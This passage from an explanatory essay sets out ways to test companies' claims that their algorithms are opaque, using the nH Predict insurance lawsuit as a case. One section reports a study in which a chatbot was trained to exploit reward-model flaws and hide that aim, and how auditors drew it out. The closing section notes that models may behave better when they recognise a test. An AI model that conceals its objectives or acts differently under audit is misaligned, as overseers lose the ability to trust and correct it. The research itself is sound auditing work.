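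When nobody has checked a claim yet, the speaker's incentives help to decide how far to believe it. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a company's system is too complex to explain and that it isn't. The company gains by pleading opacity. It would do so 90 per cent of the time if the plea were true and 60 per cent of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, her belief after hearing the plea should be

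0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 per cent

Another company loses by the same admission, perhaps because it is trying to sell to a bank that needs explanations. It would make the admission 70 per cent of the time if it were true and 5 per cent of the time if it were false. Her belief should then be

0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.05) = about 93 per cent

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how often companies falsely claim opacity. The second result also depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure. If mystery attracts some of the company's other customers, the company might make the admission 20 per cent of the time when it was false, and her belief should reach only 78 per cent. Repeated claims can also mislead her. If ten companies with the first company's motive all claim opacity, treating their claims as independent evidence would raise her belief from 50 per cent to 98. But if they are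 all repeating one trade association's talking point, their claims together count as roughly one, and her belief should stay near 60 per cent.

### Asking for outcomes and errors

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) proposes a test for claims of opacity. The test starts from what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which someone (the principal) relies on an agent whose work she can't easily observe and who may serve his own interests instead of hers. Cofone and Strandburg argue that organisations that use algorithms to make important decisions about people are often agents of the public in this sense. They may skimp on accuracy because other people suffer from the mistakes, then claim a need for secrecy to hide this.

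The test begins with how many people in each group the system approved and refused, and with its error profile, which is how many of those approvals and refusals were wrong. A competitor can't rebuild a model from its error rates, and an applicant can't use them to cheat, so Cofone and Strandburg think companies have no good reason to withhold them.

Some patterns in the figures should make an outsider suspicious. Frequent mistakes of every kind suggest that the designer didn't try very hard. Mistakes that mostly go one way need a justification. Criminal courts have one, because they would rather free ten guilty people than punish one innocent person. An insurer that wrongly refused care much more often than it wrongly paid for it would have to explain why.

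Differences between groups are even more suspicious, and an average can hide them. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a system that is right 90 per cent of the time overall, but 97 per cent of the time for one group and 65 per cent for another. These figures are consistent if the second group makes up about 22 per cent of the people.

A bad pattern doesn't prove misconduct, but the company then has to justify it and, if it can't, disclose more. For instance, it might publish where its training data came from and let an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement read the code.

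Companies often object to disclosure on the grounds that people who know a system's criteria will game it. Cofone and Strandburg reply that an accurate system is usually hard to game. A charity that hires people with five years of regular volunteering has little to fear from gaming, because anyone trying to game that criterion would have to volunteer for five years. A very inaccurate system makes so many mistakes that gaming hardly matters, and it contains few trade secrets worth copying. The gaming objection is most plausible for systems of middling quality, and the trade secrets objection is most plausible for very good systems sold in a competitive market.

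A company may also say that it doesn't know its error rates. Cofone and Strandburg would count this against the company, because anyone who uses a system for serious decisions should have measured how often it is wrong. They would require the error rates before the system could be used, which would remove much of the reward for strategic ignorance. Even a company that doesn't know which decisions were correct can count approvals and refusals in each group.

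The test has weaknesses. Someone has to decide which decisions were wrong, and experts may disagree. Error rates can also differ between groups even when a score means the same thing for everyone, as the arithmetic behind COMPAS showed. So an honest designer will sometimes bear the burden of proof and have to spend time and money explaining the pattern.

### The test applied to nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit over nH Predict, the tool that forecasts how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. According to Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, the tool compares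 them with about six million earlier patients (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group objected mainly that the patients' requests were irrelevant or too burdensome. It has not based its resistance to disclosure on complexity, so the opacity here is mostly deliberate secrecy.

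The most suspicious outcome figure comes from a US Senate inquiry, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) describes. As a judge summarised it in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. (naviHealth is the firm behind the tool, and UnitedHealth bought it in 2020.)

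Under Cofone and Strandburg's test, a jump like that is enough to justify demanding an explanation. But it doesn't show that the tool caused the denials, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, and it says it doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term hospitals, which also provide such care. The jump also doesn't show that the extra denials were wrong. UnitedHealth points out that Congress wanted private Medicare plans to control costs, so it could argue that insurers had been paying for care that patients didn't need.

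The alleged error rate is weak evidence of how often the model was wrong. The patients' *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleged that the company knew its model had a 90 per cent error rate and that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders would appeal. Potter explains that the 90 per cent is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. If there were 10,000 denials, patients would have appealed against 20 and won 18 times, and nobody would have checked the other 9,980. The true error rate could then be anywhere from 0.18 per cent, if all the unchecked denials were right, to 99.98 per cent, if they were all wrong.

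Families with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90 per cent too high. But some very ill patients have strong cases and nobody to appeal for them.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong, either. An insurer may give in because the appeal would otherwise go to an independent reviewer, and losing there would hurt the plan's official quality rating, a possibility that KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* raises. (KFF is a health policy research organisation.)

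UnitedHealth's reversal rate looks less unusual when compared with the rest of the industry's. In 2023, according to Potter, people with private Medicare plans appealed against about 12 per cent of refusals to approve care in advance, and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals. By the same reasoning as before, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from about 10 to 98 per cent. The appeal rate in the complaint is a sixtieth of Potter's, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

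A random sample gives a much better answer. In *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the US health department's inspector general reviewed 250 refusals that 15 large insurers had issued during one week in June 2019. An estimated 13 per cent of such refusals were of requests that met Medicare's rules and should have been approved. That affects many people, but it is far below 80 or 90 per cent. UnitedHealth began using naviHealth the following month, so the figure does not cover nH Predict.

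Appeals also reveal only wrongful denials, because patients don't appeal approvals. To find out whether the errors favour the insurer, independent doctors would have to review random samples of both denials and approvals. With 400 of each, they could estimate both error rates to within about five percentage points.

UnitedHealth's defence is that only doctors can refuse care, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. Nurses and therapists called care coordinators can approve care but can't refuse it, and they use the tool's forecasts to plan for patients going home. If that is right, any wrongful denials were the doctors' mistakes.

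However, the company also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs care. The coordinators have the final say over those dates, but a short forecast could still lead to an earlier review, and so an earlier chance of refusal, without the doctor seeing the forecast. Cofone cites an investigation by the news site STAT, which found that managers had told clinical staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the forecasts. Potter adds that staff who missed this target risked discipline.

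An analyst could test this by checking whether coverage tended to end on the forecast day. An accurate forecast would also produce that pattern, so she should look especially at patients whose own doctors wanted them to stay longer.

In March 2026 the judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgement. The company also had to produce its internal AI board's reviews of the tool and records of how it evaluated and disciplined care coordinators. It did not have to produce the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the tool. This resembles the staged disclosure that Cofone and Strandburg recommend, although the judge was applying the ordinary rules on what parties must disclose before trial.

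John Hilton reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that the deadline for the documents later moved to 29 April. In September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the company to amend its defence and gave the patients until 14 October to name their expert witnesses. The remaining claims are mainly about whether UnitedHealth broke its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A verdict could settle that without establishing how many decisions were wrong.

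### Comparing what a company tells different audiences

An outsider can compare what a company tells different audiences about the same system, noting the date, version and kind of understanding each statement refers to. Inconsistencies may reveal that the company is overstating or understating how well it understands the system. Customers get advertisements and contracts, while investors get annual reports. Many court filings are free online, and regulators often publish the responses to their consultations.

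UnitedHealth does fairly well on this check. It told customers in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* quotes the company telling the press that decisions "are only made by medical directors – not by AI", and the company told the court much the same. By the company's own account, the press statement isn't quite right, since care coordinators can approve care, but the lawsuit is about refusals.

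The company's internal projections may be more revealing. It paid roughly $2.5 billion for naviHealth, and the judge ordered it to produce documents on how much it expected to save on post-hospital care. If those projections relied on nH Predict to shorten stays, the company would find it hard to keep describing the tool as a planning aid. But they may have relied on something more innocent, such as arranging home care sooner.

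General warnings are poor evidence of a contradiction, because lawyers list as many risks as they can in annual reports. Specific statements are better evidence. If a company guaranteed a hospital 95 per cent accuracy in a contract and then told a court that nobody could measure accuracy, the two statements would be hard to reconcile.

### Predictions made before the result is known

People can explain almost any behaviour after the event. Someone who understands a system should be able to predict things about it that others can't, so an outsider should ask for predictions before anyone knows the result.

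Suppose a vendor says that its credit model decides mainly on income and missed payments. The outsider picks 200 new applications, and people who have only this explanation to go on write down what they think the model will decide. They give their answers to a third party before anyone runs the model. If the model approves 90 per cent of applicants, anyone can be right 90 per cent of the time by always guessing "approve", so a score of 92 per cent isn't very impressive:

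skill = (score with the explanation − score without it) ÷ (100 − score without it)

= (92 − 90) ÷ (100 − 90) = 20 per cent

As with the skill scores for Exxon's climate forecasts, zero means that the explanation added nothing.

The outsider should choose the cases, because a vendor could choose easy ones. She should include pairs that differ in only one respect, such as the same applicant at two addresses. If the vendor's explanation leaves out addresses, both applications should get the same decision. A difference can expose some fairwashed explanations, which make an unfair model look fair, but only if she varies the right thing.

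A claim about a model's internal mechanism should also predict what happens when someone interferes with that mechanism. Anthropic's researchers tested such a prediction by suppressing Claude's internal representation of "rabbit", and Claude chose a different rhyme. Even many successful predictions support the explanation only for cases like the ones tested.

### Random models and simple baselines

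Companies often explain an image model's decision with a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried a simple test for bad maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the last, and redrew the maps. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that showed what the original network had learned should change.

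Maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation looked much the same when the model's weights were random, apparently because the method mostly traced the edges in the photograph. A doctor who saw such a map outline a tumour might think the model had detected the tumour, but the map would have outlined it even with random weights. Two other methods passed the check.

Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that some of the check's results came from the choice of images and tasks, not from faults in the methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023), Alexander Binder and colleagues showed that maps of meaningless noise can easily pass. They also noted that strong signals from the earlier layers still get through when the later layers are random, so even a faithful map may change only a little. Failing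 the check is therefore a reason to investigate a method further, and passing it is very weak evidence that the method is faithful.

Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, training sparse autoencoders on models with random weights. The features they found got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models, so a high score alone doesn't show that anyone has discovered what a model learned. This doesn't mean that the features of trained models are illusions. A feature that responds to the word "Tuesday" may exist in a random network too, because the word is in the input text.

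An explanation or tool should also outperform a simple baseline. Google DeepMind's researchers learned how little their sparse autoencoders added in one task only when they compared them with a basic classifier, and a two-factor formula did as well as COMPAS. But a comparison shows very little if a vendor spent a year improving its own method and an afternoon on the baseline, so an outsider can ask who built the baseline and how much effort they put into it.

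### A game of finding a hidden objective

Claims about a model's ultimate aims are the hardest to test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) tested how well researchers could identify such aims. They gave a model a secret objective, then asked other researchers to find it.

During training, a program called a reward model often scores a chatbot's answers by estimating how much people would like them. Marks and his colleagues invented 52 flaws that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a chatbot on made-up documents describing the flaws, then rewarded it for exploiting most of them. The chatbot also exploited the remaining flaws, which appeared only in the documents. This suggested that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. The researchers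 also trained it not to reveal this aim.

Four teams then had three days to look for anything worrying about the model and explain it. Three of them could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the data, used sparse autoencoders and tried to trick the model into revealing the objective. The model had learned not to reveal it when writing its own side of a conversation, but could do so when asked to write the user's side. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective.

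The game shows that researchers can sometimes discover a model's hidden objective without knowing the answer in advance. This is much better evidence of understanding than an explanation produced after the answer is known. But the game involved only one model and four teams, so its success rate of three out of four shouldn't be applied elsewhere. The fourth team had limited access, but it may also have been unlucky. The training data also contained documents that described the flaws outright, and a real model's training data might contain no such evidence of its objective. Because the game didn't include a model without a hidden objective, the results can't show how often auditors would wrongly report one.

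*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, suggests that access to the weights is less decisive. It consists of 56 models with hidden behaviours, which an AI agent tried to uncover using different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that simply sent the models many varied prompts.

### Who can get access, and what auditors want

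| Test | Access needed | Who can get it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing statements | Published documents and court filings | Anyone |
| Outcomes and error profiles | Decisions by group, and expert review of a random sample | The company; customers who insist; regulators; people who sue |
| Predictions made in advance | Permission to run the system on new cases | Anyone, for public chatbots and open-weight models; customers, during a trial |
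| Random-model check | The weights | Anyone, for open-weight models; otherwise the company and people it lets in |
| Search for hidden objectives | Ideally the weights and training data | Mostly the company and auditors it invites |

Even open-weight models often come without their training data, so outsiders can rarely repeat everything the winning teams did. A rejected applicant or a patient usually has the least access, and may need a journalist, regulator, court or member of Congress to ask on their behalf. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, describes how two senators demanded records from UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana after inspector general reports on refusals of care. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models.

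Buyers are in the best position to test a vendor's claims before they sign a contract. Cofone advises them to ask at that stage for error rates, both overall and for different groups. If the vendor refuses, the buyer should ask what harm disclosing them would do. Trade secrecy doesn't justify withholding error counts, even if it may justify withholding source code.

Outsiders who can't run the tests themselves have to rely on auditors, who have interests of their own. An auditor paid by the AI company may want to be hired again, and one who depends on the company for access may be reluctant to annoy it. Auditors can also gain by exaggerating problems, especially if they sell the remedy.

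Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how such incentives affect pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just within the limit when they were above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. AI companies could likewise let someone else choose and pay their auditors. Cofone and Strandburg warn that any go-between can become another agent who needs watching.

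An honest audit can still leave out the most important question if its scope is too narrow. In November 2026 UnitedHealth published a review of its insurer's medical policies, which help determine whether patients get care. The review found minor problems with how the company develops these policies. But Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that it did not look at how staff apply them. A patient wrongly refused care would have learned nothing from the audit about her own case.

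### A checklist and its limits

1. Which system and version is the claim about, what kind of understanding does it involve, and who has it or lacks it?
2. What does the speaker gain or lose by saying this?
3. How often is the system wrong, in which direction, and for which groups? Do the figures come from a random sample or only from people who complained?
4. If the company won't answer, what harm would that particular answer do?
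5. What has it told customers, investors, courts and regulators about the same system?
6. Can people who have the explanation predict new cases that an outsider chose, better than people who don't have it?
7. Would the explanation look the same for a random model, and does it beat a simple method?
8. Who chose and paid the auditor, what could the auditor not see, and who decided what to publish?

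These questions can show that a company overstated or understated what it knew, but they seldom show whether it lied. When experts fail to explain a system, their failure shows that the problem is hard for them with the tools they have, but it doesn't prove that nobody will ever explain it. An outsider can fairly conclude that a decision is currently unexplained, which is often all she needs to know.

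An audit that finds no hidden objective is also hard to interpret. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has one, and that auditors never raise false alarms. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 3 per cent if the auditors would detect a hidden objective 75 per cent of the time, but only to about 7 per cent if they would detect it 30 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the real detection rate for frontier models, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than it does later.

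Even exact error rates would leave some questions open. If independent doctors found that an insurer wrongly refused 5 per cent of requests and wrongly approved 5 per cent, people could still disagree about whether that was good enough, because the two errors do different kinds of harm. Wrongly approving an extra week in a nursing home costs money, while a patient wrongly refused that week may go home too early, fall and break a hip.
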